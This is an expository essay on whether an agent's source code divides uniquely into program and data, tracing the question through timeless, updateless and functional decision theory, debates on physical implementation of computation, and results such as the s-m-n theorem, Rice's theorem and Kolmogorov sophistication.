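# Whether an agent's source code can be cleanly separated into program and data for decision theory

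## Decision theories that treat the agent as a program

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists evaluate the action itself, by what would follow from it or by what the agent would learn from having taken it. From 2009 on, several writers proposed evaluating the output of the program that the agent runs instead. An agent built this way chooses the output that would be best for its decision procedure to return, taking into account the consequences everywhere that procedure runs, including in the mind of someone predicting the agent.

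This advice needs a line through the agent, with a fixed procedure on one side and the material it works on at the other. A toy agent that accepts or refuses offers of money is enough to introduce the terms:

```
threshold = 50

def decide(offer):
    if offer >= threshold:
        return "accept"
    else:
        return "refuse"
```

The full text is the agent's *source code*. If we treat the function `decide` as the agent's fixed decision procedure, then `decide` is the *program* and everything it runs on is the *data*. Here the data are the offer and the setting `threshold`, but a more complex agent's data would also include its observations and memories. A *split* is any division of an agent into program and data.

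The *input* is only the part of the data that a decision theory lets the agent's output vary with. If a theorist holds the threshold at 50 and asks what the agent should return for each offer, the offer alone is the input. A *policy* assigns an action to every possible input. If the only possible offers are 40 and 60, there are four policies, and the code above carries out the one that refuses 40 and accepts 60. An *instance* is one run of the program on particular data. If one computer runs `decide` on an offer of 40 and another runs it on an offer of 60, there are two instances of the same program.

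### Why evaluate an output rather than an act

The usual starting point is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000; box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she has been right 99% of the time.

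The two established theories disagree about what to do. Under evidential decision theory an agent picks the act that it would be most glad to learn it had performed. Under causal decision theory it picks the act with the best effects. Both rules add up the utility u of each possible outcome o, weighted by a probability, and they differ only in the probability:

```
evidential:   Σ u(o) · p(o | a)
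causal:       Σ u(o) · p(o | do(a))
```

Here p(o | a) is the ordinary probability of the outcome given the act. The expression do(a) denotes an intervention, a device introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To intervene, we set the act to a, cut it off from its causes, and recompute only its effects.

The evidential agent values taking box B alone at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both at $11,000, since box B then contains the million only 1% of the time. The causal agent reasons that its act cannot change what is already in the box, so taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the probability that box B is full. It takes both, and the predictor, having predicted this, has usually left box B empty.

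A copy of the agent causes the same problem as a predictor. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider this game played by two identical deterministic agents. A causal agent assigns probability p to its opponent's cooperating, holds p fixed, and calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each. But the calculation gives weight to cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, and this is impossible for identical deterministic agents in identical positions.

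Evidential decision theory also gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but the objection to it is that it takes too many correlations into account. Suppose a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard telling, an evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be bad news, although quitting doesn't reduce its risk of cancer. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent that knows its own desires learns nothing further from its act, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking problem badly confused. They put more weight on a blackmail case. An honest predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the recipient's house is free of termites and the recipient will pay, or the house has termites and the recipient will not pay. The evidential agent pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying proves that the house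 is free of termites, even though the payment has no effect on whether it has them.

On their account, a predictor differs from a lesion because it works out what the agent's procedure will return, while a lesion does no such calculation. They compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither display causes the other, yet it makes little sense to imagine one of them correctly showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. An agent that evaluates the output of its computation therefore keeps its link to predictors and copies but not to lesions. Causal theorists reject this as an account of rational choice and hold that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrationality, but it still shows why someone would want a computation in the formula.

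### Timeless decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised his timeless decision theory in the August 2009 LessWrong forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. His one-sentence version is to choose as though controlling the output of "the abstract computation you implement", along with the output of every other instance and simulation of that computation.

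The procedure has three steps. The agent draws a causal graph in which some nodes stand for the still unknown outputs of known computations. It conditions on what it knows of the initial state of its own computation. Then it intervenes on the node for that computation's output and compares the results. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives the core of the rule in words and puts off the formal version. In the notation above it comes to this:

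```
timeless:   choose the a that maximises   Σ u(o) · p(o | do(C = a), s)
```

C is the output of the abstract computation and s is its known initial state. The rule has the same structure as the causal rule, except that the intervention is on the computation behind the physical act instead of on the act itself.

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent called Andy decides after the predictor has simulated him. Andy and the simulation are two instances of one computation. When the computation considers an output, it supposes that both instances return it, so box B is full if the output is "box B alone" and empty if it is "both boxes". It therefore returns "box B alone". The supposition that it returns "both boxes" is then a logical counterfactual, a supposition that a fixed computation returns an output other than the one it actually returns.

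The agent also conditions on its initial state, which keeps it from treating its choice as further evidence about the lesion. If it knows that it likes smoking, it has already learned whatever that liking reveals about the lesion. The initial state is therefore data the agent takes as known, and the abstract computation is the program.

Treating an agent as a program requires choosing how abstractly to describe its computation. In an example from Yudkowsky, Mary calculates whether Mary should chew gum to maximise Mary's expected utility, and Norman calculates the same about Norman. Read literally, these are different calculations, with different names, inputs and parameters. Yudkowsky counts them as in a sense the same "on the appropriate level of abstraction", because replacing each name with "I" removes the difference. That qualification moves the names out of the program and into the data,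 which seems natural enough, but the example supplies no general test for what else may be moved.

### Updateless decision theory

The computer scientist Wei Dai published a proposal on the same forum in the same month. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its source code S and to a bit string X that holds all of its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string Y. The paper then asks what follows if S, on input X, returns Y rather than some other string Z.

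Any program that calls S with X therefore receives Y. Dai extends this to the physical world by treating the universe as a program with S somewhere inside it. Since the agent may not know which universe it is in, its designer builds into S a list of programs the agent cares about (P1, P2, P3, ...) and a utility function U over the ways those programs might run. S then scores each candidate output as follows.

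1. It supposes that S returns Y on input X.
2. It estimates how probable each combined execution history E of the listed programs would then be. Dai calls the component that supplies these estimates a "mathematical intuition" and leaves its workings open.
3. It multiplies each probability by the utility of the history, adds up the products, and returns the Y with the highest total.

The note *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, by Tyrrell McAllister, writes the total with M for the mathematical intuition:

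```
updateless, version 1:     EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)
```

S does not discard the universes that its input seems to rule out. It is *updateless*, meaning that it judges its options under a fixed prior without first conditioning on its input. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays it $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the prediction is perfect. If S returns "give" on the input "heads", it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. So S pays, even when its input shows that the coin came up heads.

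The LessWrong reference entry on *updateless decision theory* describes version 1 as dropping the observations. The probabilities do ignore them, but X still specifies which call to S the output answers, so an agent with a different X would be determining the output of a different call.

In February 2010 Dai revised the theory because of a case in which two copies with different inputs do best by acting differently. Version 1.1 scores whole policies. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs that the algorithm might be implementing, it computes

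```
updateless, version 1.1:   EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)
```

It then finds the best mapping, f*, and on receiving X returns f*(X). McAllister points out that the agent can do all of this arithmetic before any input arrives, then just look up the answer. For the toy agent with two possible offers, version 1.1 compares the four policies listed earlier.

Dai is fairly explicit about where the line falls. Memories and sensory data go into X, while the preferences and the list of universes they concern go into S.

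### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory as a rule that a philosopher could set beside the causal and evidential ones, and it has since taken the place of the timeless theory, according to LessWrong's entry on *Timeless Decision Theory*. Their agent has a probability distribution P, a graph G and an observation x. The graph shows how changes spread, through physical causes and also through logical connections such as the one between the two calculators. The rule is

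```
FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises   E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )
```

E is the expected value and V is the utility of the outcome. FDT(P, G, x) appears twice with different meanings. On the left, it is the action the agent takes. Inside the brackets, it names a node in the agent's model that represents what the procedure returns on exactly these arguments. The agent can name that node without knowing its value, so the definition is not viciously circular.

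Functional decision theory treats an observation as an argument to the agent's decision function. A functional agent that sees something new therefore intervenes on a different node, whereas a causal agent updates its probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is transparent too, and the predictor fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent will take B alone on seeing it full. A functional agent that sees a full box intervenes only on the node for "full", not the one for "empty". Returning "box B alone" at that node is worth slightly over $990,000, while returning "both" is worth at most $11,000, because an agent that returns "both" would probably never have seen a full box. The agent therefore takes only box B and leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would rather have the agent choose among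 policies than among single actions, as Dai's version 1.1 does, though this makes no difference to the problems in the paper.

Functional decision theory puts the line between program and data in yet another place. Dai codes preferences into S, whereas in the formula for functional decision theory they enter through P, along with all of the agent's beliefs, and little more than the instruction to maximise stays fixed. The paper's wording does not quite follow this division. In its treatment of the smoking problem, an agent may have either of two utility functions, and so either of two models. Under the formula, these are two sets of arguments to one procedure, but Yudkowsky and Soares speak of two decision functions that the agent could be running. Both descriptions lead to the same calculated results, since the agent intervenes only on the node that carries its own preferences, but they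 disagree about what the agent's program is.

### The split as something given

All of these formulas need a split before anyone can apply them. Dai stipulates S and X in setting up the problem. McAllister formally requires anyone specifying an updateless algorithm to first supply its sets of possible inputs and outputs. Yudkowsky relies on an appropriate level of abstraction, and a functional agent needs a graph in which the right node already has a name. Soares and Fallenstein are the most open about this. They assume that the set of possible observations is given, leave aside what makes something an observation, and later list that question among those a finished theory would have to answer.

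The assumption is harmless for many purposes, because textbook problems specify the agent's observations and options. It is more questionable in a theory whose central instruction refers to the agent's own program. Suppose a second agent is identical to the toy agent except that its threshold is 45. If the threshold is part of the program, the agents run different programs, and the first chooses only for itself. If the threshold is an input, they are two instances of one program, and an agent choosing a policy for that program chooses for both. The source code is the same on either reading, so the code alone does not settle which split is correct, or whether either is.

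## The objection that no agent has a unique program

The economist Robin Hanson made this objection in a 2009 LessWrong post, *What Program Are You?*. He was responding to Yudkowsky's summaries of timeless decision theory, which refer to an agent's computation and its initial state as if there were only one way to separate them. His argument, with its unstated steps filled in, is as follows.

1. The theory tells an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of its program, everywhere that program runs.
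2. An agent is a physical object, and we can describe any physical object O as a pair (P, D), a program P running on data D, in a very large number of ways.
3. Neither the object nor the theory marks one of these pairs as the correct one.
4. Different pairs assign the agent different programs, which run in different places, so the theory's advice can change from one pair to another.
5. The theory therefore gives no definite advice until someone supplies a split.

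The objection depends mostly on premise 3. Hanson can accept that some splits are more natural than others, and people may well agree on an obvious split for most agents. But a defender of the theory still has to explain why the obvious split should determine what it is rational to do.

Hanson illustrates the range of possible splits with two extremes. We can treat the laws of physics as the program and the arrangement of particles and fields as the data. Every object then runs the same program, and the agent should choose as if it controlled all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the opponent's move would also be an output of the agent's program, so the agent could "choose" to defect while its opponent cooperates, and expect a payoff of 3. We can also treat each distinct physical state as its own program, with no data. An opponent that differs from the agent by one atom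 then runs a different program, and the agent controls only its own current physical state. Unless the agent has some other reason to link the two moves, it takes the opponent's move as fixed and defects. Much of what the theory's supporters want from it is cooperation between near-identical copies, which requires a split somewhere between these extremes.

The argument depends on two claims that need separate support. The first is that the physical facts about an object do not determine which program it runs. The second is that even an agent's full source code does not determine which part of it is the program. Both claims matter for humans, since nobody has a listing of the program in a human brain. We do have the listing for the toy agent with its threshold of 50, so only the second claim seems to matter there. Philosophers have argued over the first claim for decades, mostly because of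 its implications for theories of the mind.

### Whether a rock can run any program

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended an extreme version of the claim about physics. He argued that every ordinary open system, roughly any object exposed to outside influences, goes through the steps of every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a fixed rule for moving from one to the next. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) states the theorem only for automata without input or output that run for a finite number of steps. It also presents the philosopher John Searle's thesis that, for any program, any sufficiently complex object has some description under which it implements that program.

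Putnam's construction can match a rock to an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch the rock for four seconds as the sun warms it. The rock is in a slightly different physical state each second, so call these states r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. We can also match the rock to an automaton that goes through A, B, C, A by defining A as "r1 or r4", B as r2 and C as r3.

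Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the argument fails but shows the need for a proper account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out. The usual reply is that a match with one actual run is not enough. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses multiplication as an example. Even if we can map one of a device's runs onto 3 × 3 = 9, the device implements multiplication only if it would also have returned the right products for other numbers. The rock fails this test because, if a cloud had covered the sun, it would have entered states that our definition doesn't mention, and nothing about the rock would have kept it to the automaton's rule.

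As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Chalmers describes a computation as an automaton whose state is a list of values. For a physical system to implement it, he also requires the system to divide into suitable parts whose causal relations have the same structure as the automaton's transitions. This rules out grouping whole states of a rock and calling the result a computation.

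Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gave up Putnam's full conclusion and defended a weaker one about a program's trace, the sequence of states it actually passes through over a limited time. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still builds on Putnam's premise. If a suitable mapping makes any object implement any computation for a while, and if computation alone determines consciousness, then rocks, rivers and the economy can be conscious. The paper uses this result to argue that computation is not an intrinsic property of physical systems.

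Bishop's weaker claim may be enough for an argument about consciousness, because an experience presumably depends on what actually happens. The claim is much less useful against the decision theories described earlier, which compare what would follow from each output the program might return. Suppose we map the fourth second of the rock's warming onto the output "cooperate". If the agent's program had returned "defect", the rock would have warmed in the same way, and only our mapping would have changed. Nothing about the rock depends on the agent's output, so the agent has no reason to include the rock in its calculation.

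### Systems with more than one accurate description

These replies do not refute a more modest claim by the philosopher Oron Shagrir. He argues that existing theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow a single system to implement several different complex automata at once. A single electronic gate illustrates the basic idea. Suppose its output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise.

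| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The gate computes AND if high means 1 and OR if high means 0. Both readings are correct for all four pairs of inputs, so requiring correct behaviour under other inputs excludes neither. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* uses a system of this kind and lets the choice between AND and OR depend on whatever receives the output.

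Two models of the same system can differ in more than their labels. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four inputs and three gates, each of which returns 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they don't. One gate compares inputs 1 and 2, another compares inputs 3 and 4, and the last compares their results. They also give a second model of the circuit, in which one part compares inputs 1 and 2, another calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. The values in either model can be worked out from the values in the other, but the models differ in which changes count as changing one part and leaving the others alone.

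Geiger and colleagues propose a general test for implementation. A low-level system L implements a high-level computation H if translating and intervening can be done in either order with the same result:

```
translate( run L after intervention i )  =  run H after the translation of i
```

This is considerably stricter than matching a single run, since the equation has to hold for every intervention the theorist allows. But the theorist still has to decide which interventions and translations to allow. They point out that if any translation is allowed, the triviality problem comes back, and every neural network implements every algorithm.

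One response is to include the user in the definition of implementation. Rapaport (2005), in *Implementation is semantic interpretation*, treats implementation as a relation among at least three things: an abstraction, a medium, and whatever implements the abstraction in that medium. For example, a programmer can implement a stack (a store where items are added and removed only at the top) with an array or a linked list. Rapaport adds that the relation arguably also includes the agent who does the implementing, and perhaps that agent's purpose. If he is right, the gate computes AND when an engineer uses it as an AND gate, and there may be no further physical fact about which function it computes.

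### MacAskill's two calculators

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, used this kind of indeterminacy to argue against functional decision theory. The theory links an agent to its copies and predictors through a relation between separate implementations of the same mathematical function. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call this relation subjunctive dependence. The theory therefore has to distinguish these implementations from processes that are merely correlated with the agent's choice. MacAskill argues that no objective fact separates the two groups.

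MacAskill's example uses two calculators, an ordinary one and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If we enter 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5. Perhaps the minus sign means the same in the foreign country as it does here, in which case the foreign calculator adds the numbers and returns the negative of the sum. Or perhaps a minus sign marks a positive number there, in which case both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they are "really" running the same algorithm has no answer until someone interprets the symbols.

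MacAskill then applies this to a predictor who simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem. The agent should take only box B if the simulation's symbols are interpreted so that she ran the agent's algorithm, but both boxes if they are interpreted so that she ran something else. He considers the choice of interpretation arbitrary, and he thinks that requiring only a similar algorithm instead of an identical one would face the same difficulty.

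In the discussion under MacAskill's note, a commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their outputs correspond one to one, as they would if the calculators used different numeral systems. An agent whose simulation answers in French can still compare the pair "one-box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two-box" and "deux boîtes", and see that the first pair pays better. The commenter chose this correspondence because it is the one relevant to the problem. The agent and the simulation differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but those differences do not affect the contents of the box.

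This seems right about notation. Suppose the simulation reports its result by switching a lamp on or off, and a mechanism fills box B if the lamp is on. We can read the lit lamp as "one box" or as "both boxes", but our reading doesn't affect when the mechanism fills the box. The agent needs to know which of its own outputs goes with a lit lamp, and our reading doesn't change that either. Yudkowsky made a related reply to Hanson in 2009, using a pocket calculator as his example.

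MacAskill has a second argument, which the reply about notation does not address. He says a defender's best option is to give a convincing account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm. But most such accounts rely on mappings from physical to computational states. Many mappings are usually available, so these accounts imply that many processes run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to suppose that a different choice would come with a different economy, which could change the value of its options in ways unrelated to the decision.

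How damaging this is depends on the kind of match. If part of the economy really did track the agent's decision procedure across all possible inputs, functional decision theorists could accept the consequence, strange as it is, since they already accept such a link between two calculators with no causal connection. If the match exists only because someone chose a convenient mapping afterwards, the economy is like the rock, and the agent can ignore it. But telling these cases apart requires a criterion for genuine implementation, which functional decision theory doesn't supply. A defender of the theory who had seen MacAskill's draft agreed in a comment that a successful account must not have the result he describes, and called this one of the main obstacles to finding one.

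The same commenter offered two further defences. First, suppositions about a program's output may be subjective, like a Bayesian's probabilities, so an agent can use them without first discovering an objective fact. The commenter admitted that adding more indeterminacy is still a drawback. Second, we need facts about which computations are running anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. This second defence will persuade people who already think that minds are computations, but *From Maps to Metabolism* rejects that assumption. MacAskill allows that a version of the theory could perhaps overcome indeterminacy with very major work, but he sees little reason to attempt it because of his other objections.

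### A criterion for which computations a world runs

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to define which computations a world runs. Each hypothesis in their theory is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the output of every program. It may, for example, link a certain pixel on a screen to the output of a certain program. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about computations the physical state reveals. Kosoy explained the idea informally to Daniel Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. We suppose first that a program returns 0, then that it returns 1, and compare how the physical universe would look. If it would look completely different, the universe is running the program. If it would look the same, we have no grounds for saying so. Intermediate cases get a probability.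 For example, if a lamp would be on with probability 0.5 when the program returns 0 and 0.8 when it returns 1, the two distributions overlap by 0.7, and the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.7. An agent that knows its own source code can use the same test to find itself. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the world would look different depending on which hand the agent's code raises when its input is a red room.

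This gives the right verdict on the rock, which warms in the same way whatever the agent's program returns. But the criterion can only establish that a computation is definitely running, never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on it. Kosoy and Appel find that this forces an agent's preferences into an odd form. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must rank death as the worst possible outcome and can never be worse off for having an extra copy. The verdicts also depend on a hypothesis about how physics and computation are connected, which the agent has to learn from evidence, starting from a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel also take the agent's source code as given, as a program whose input is the history of its observations and actions. So they address the claim about physics but assume a split between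 program and data.

### An agent with written source code

The objection from physics has little force against an agent with written source code. The rules of the programming language determine what each line does on every input, and engineers build the computer to follow those rules even on inputs it never receives. The toy agent, for example, refuses an offer of 40 but would have accepted 60. An invented mapping under which the same chip plays chess would fail as soon as we asked how the chip would respond to a different position. We still have some freedom in how to label the outputs, but this seems harmless. Recognising the same program elsewhere is a more serious difficulty, for instance when a predictor has rewritten it in another language and runs it on other hardware, because the agent's own source code does not settle what counts as the same program.

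None of this defeats Hanson's argument, because his two extremes are not invented mappings. If the particles in an agent had been arranged differently, the laws of physics would have produced a different result. The description "the laws of physics, running on this arrangement" is therefore accurate under every alternative arrangement, so it passes the test that the rock fails. For a designed agent, we can set this description aside by saying we are interested in the source code and not the hardware, but the same choice then arises within the source code.

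If the toy agent and its twin with a threshold of 45 are each offered 47, the toy agent refuses and the twin accepts. We can describe them as two programs, or as one program that takes the threshold as data and returns "refuse" on (50, 47) and "accept" on (45, 47). Both descriptions give the same account of what each agent does and what it would do with any other offer or threshold. A test of implementation compares a description with a system's actual and possible behaviour, so even the strictest test cannot favour one of these splits over the other. Much more than the threshold can also be treated as data, since on a universal machine, which takes the description of any program as input, the entire text of `decide` is data.

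## Code and data in universal computation

In the 2009 discussion of Hanson's post, one commenter objected that any way of dividing something into program and data seems arbitrary. The commenter added that many programming languages don't distinguish code from data, and that a universal machine must interpret its input as a program at some point. Both remarks are about written code, so they apply to a designed agent whose complete source code is available. They rest on results from the theory of computation, the oldest of which date from the 1930s. In *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, Grassberger (2012) credits Alan Turing with seeing that the distinction between program and data "is not fundamental".

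### Universal machines and specialisation

Every program is a finite text, so we can list all programs in order and number them. Let f_e be the function that program number e computes. It may be undefined on some inputs, because a program can run forever without returning anything. Turing showed that a single program U can do the work of all the others:

```
U(e, x) = f_e(x)
```

U takes a program's number and an input, and returns whatever that program would return on that input. The number e is data on the left of the equation and identifies the program on the right. *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) explains that programming languages can also be universal, meaning that they can implement any program from any other language after a suitable translation.

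Information can also move from data to program. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that there is a computable function s such that, for every program e with two inputs and every value x,

```
f_s(e,x)(y) = f_e(x, y)
```

Here s(e, x) is the number of a new program that needs only y, because x is already in its code. This is *specialisation*, and the result is called the s-m-n theorem because the general version fixes m inputs and leaves n open. The function s only adds an instruction at the top of program e's text that sets the first input to x, so it never has to run e.

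Both equations apply to the toy agent. Its threshold of 50 is a reserve price, the lowest offer it will accept. Let r be the reserve price and y the offer, and let a be the number of the general rule "accept if y is at least r, otherwise refuse". We can then split the agent into program and data in at least three ways.

| Split | Program | Data | Offer of 40 | Offer of 60 | Other inputs the program can take |
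|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | f_a | r = 50, and the offer | refuse | accept | any other reserve price |
| Specialised rule | f_b, where b = s(a, 50) | the offer | refuse | accept | none |
| Interpreter | U | the rule b, and the offer | refuse | accept | any other program |

The three give the same action on every offer, not just on 40 and 60, since for any y

```
U(b, y) = f_b(y) = f_a(50, y)
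```

The first equality is the definition of the universal machine and the second is the s-m-n theorem. The splits differ only in what other inputs we could have given the program. The general rule also determines what happens at a reserve price of 45, and the interpreter also determines what happens if we replace the rule with a chess program. The specialised rule covers neither case. So the twin with a threshold of 45 shares the toy agent's program under the first split but not under the second. Under the third, every agent that has source code shares the same program, the interpreter, which makes it the software counterpart of Hanson's "laws of physics" extreme.

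Even the offer can be treated as the program. If we define a new machine V by V(y, e) = U(e, y), then an offer of 60 is a program for V that takes rules as its data and returns what each rule does with 60. This is mathematically valid, though few people would describe an auction this way. Another commenter made a similar point about people in 2009, calling the visual system an interpreter for a program that arrives as light.

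### Code as data in ordinary computers

The same freedom exists in everyday software. A stored-program computer keeps instructions and numbers in one memory, and a pattern of bits there counts as an instruction only when the processor executes it. If the toy agent runs in Python, the processor usually executes the Python interpreter rather than `decide` itself. The interpreter reads a compiled form of `decide` from memory, much as it reads the offer. A compiler for another language might detect that the threshold never changes and write 50 directly into the comparison instruction. That would move the reserve price from data to code without the programmer asking for it.

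In Lisp, a language from the late 1950s, programs and data have the same form. The expression `(>= offer 50)` tests whether the offer is at least 50. With a single quotation mark in front of it, the same expression is a list of three items. Another program can replace the third item with 45 and then run the result.

Partial evaluation is specialisation with optimisation. A partial evaluator takes a program and some of its inputs, does all the work that depends only on those inputs, and outputs a program for the rest that is usually faster, though it may be longer. For example, given a program that raises x to the power n, and the input n = 3, it can return `x * x * x`. The number 3 appears nowhere in that text, so the former input no longer exists as a separate piece of data. Partial evaluation can also turn the interpreter split into the specialised one. Given the Python interpreter and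 the text of `decide`, a partial evaluator produces a version of `decide` that no longer needs the interpreter.

These examples show that programmers can move the line between program and data, but a defender of the usual split could still hope that one position is special. For instance, each agent might have a smallest program, or there might be a way to measure how much of the code is really program.

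### Minimal machines and Rice's theorem

A unique smallest machine does exist for finite automata once we fix an interface, which specifies what counts as input and output. Suppose a version of the toy agent receives its offer in coins of 25, and after each coin its output shows whether the total has reached 50. Two input histories are equivalent if the agent's output is the same after both, and would still be the same if both were followed by the same further coins. The three classes of history are no coins, one coin, and two or more coins.

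By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can produce a pattern of acceptance and refusal exactly when there are finitely many such classes. The smallest automaton has one state for each class, and any two smallest automata are the same except for the names of their states. Our coin agent therefore has a unique minimal machine with three states. We can recover this machine from the agent's behaviour, no matter how its programmer organised the code.

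But the result depends on the interface. Suppose the agent also has a switch that sets its reserve price to 25 or 50 at any time. If we count the switch as an input, the minimal machine has to remember more:

| Total so far | Reserve price | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | refuse |
| 0 | 25 | refuse |
| 25 | 50 | refuse |
| 25 | 25 | accept |
| 50 or more | either | accept |

No two of these five states are equivalent, because for any two, some sequence of coins and switch settings gives different outputs. If we instead regard the switch as part of the machine, fixed at 50, we get the three-state machine again. Both machines are minimal and describe the device correctly. The theorem gives the minimal machine for each interface but doesn't determine which interface to use.

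The division between program and data also depends on when the history begins. Once the agent has received one coin, two states are enough to describe everything it can still do if the switch stays at 50. That coin is data the machine has received if we start the history before it, but part of how the machine is built if we start after it.

General programs are harder to compare. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has such a property, unless every program has it or none does. "Computes the same function as `decide`" is such a property. To see why no algorithm can decide it in general, we can take any program p and any input x and build a program q that works as follows.

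1. Run p on x and throw away the result.
2. Return `decide(offer)`.

If p stops on x, then q computes the same function as `decide`. If p never stops on x, q never returns. An algorithm that could always determine whether q and `decide` compute the same function could therefore determine whether any given program stops on a given input, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

This limits what a general method can do, but many particular cases are easy. We can prove that `offer >= 50` and `not (offer < 50)` always agree, and we can compare two programs completely if they always halt and there are only a few inputs to try. Rice's theorem also leaves a definite answer to whether two programs compute the same function, even when no algorithm can find it.

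It is even possible to give every computable function, including those undefined on some inputs, exactly one program. The mathematician Richard Friedberg constructed a numbering that does this. But no algorithm can translate ordinary programs into Friedberg's numbers. If one could, we could decide whether two programs compute the same function by translating both and comparing the results, which Rice's theorem rules out.

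Friedberg's numbering would not help us choose between the toy agent's three splits, because they use three different functions, each of which would have its own number. One function takes a reserve price and an offer, one takes only an offer, and one takes a program and an offer. We would still need to decide which of them the agent's decision procedure computes, and that is a separate problem from recognising when two texts compute the same function.

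### Measuring the program part of a string

Another approach is to look for the program part by compression. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Its value depends on the universal machine that runs the program, but *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) state as a proposition that the values for any two universal machines differ by at most a constant, whatever the string. This is because one universal machine can run another's programs with an emulator whose length doesn't depend on x.

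We need to choose one computer before measuring the complexity of strings. Grassberger points out that if we could choose a new computer for each string, we could build one that prints that string when given the single digit 0. Every string would then have a complexity of 1, because all of its information would be in the computer.

Kolmogorov complexity counts structure and noise together. A long record of coin tosses has very high complexity but almost no structure. In 1974 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed separating the two by describing a string x in two parts. The first part is a model that captures the regularities in x, and the second is the information needed to distinguish x from everything else that fits the model. His *structure function* gives, for each limit on the model's complexity, the size of the smallest set containing x that a model within the limit can describe.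 In 1988 the computer scientist Moshe Koppel developed the idea and called the size of the structural part *sophistication*. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) reports that random strings have high complexity but low sophistication under Koppel's definition, because they have no structure to describe.

Vitányi (2006), in *Meaningful Information*, develops the version closest to a split between program and data. He looks for a function f and a string d such that f(d) = x, and defines

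```
soph(x) = the smallest K(f) for which   K(f) + length(d) ≈ K(x)
```

The sign ≈ means equal up to a constant that doesn't depend on x, so f and d together must be about as short as the shortest description of x. Among all such pairs, we choose the one with the simplest f. For a string that repeats the pattern 01, f contains the pattern and d is the number of repetitions. For a typical record of coin tosses, f copies its input and d contains the whole record, so the sophistication is about zero. At the other extreme, Vitányi proves that some strings have nearly all of their information in f.

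The universal machine almost ruins this definition. If f can be any program, we can always choose f = U and put the old program inside the data:

```
U(f, d) = f(d) = x
```

The data are now longer, but the total length barely changes, and U has a fixed size. This definition therefore always selects the interpreter split, and every string has a sophistication of about zero. Vitányi instead requires f to be *total*, meaning that it must return a value on every input. No total program can run all the other total programs. If W were one, then the program that returns W(x, x) + 1 on input x would also be total, but for each program W runs, it would give a different output on at least one input. Vitányi finds that the restricted definition gives a nontrivial separation. It also gives nearly the same amount of structure whether the models are finite sets, probability distributions or total functions.

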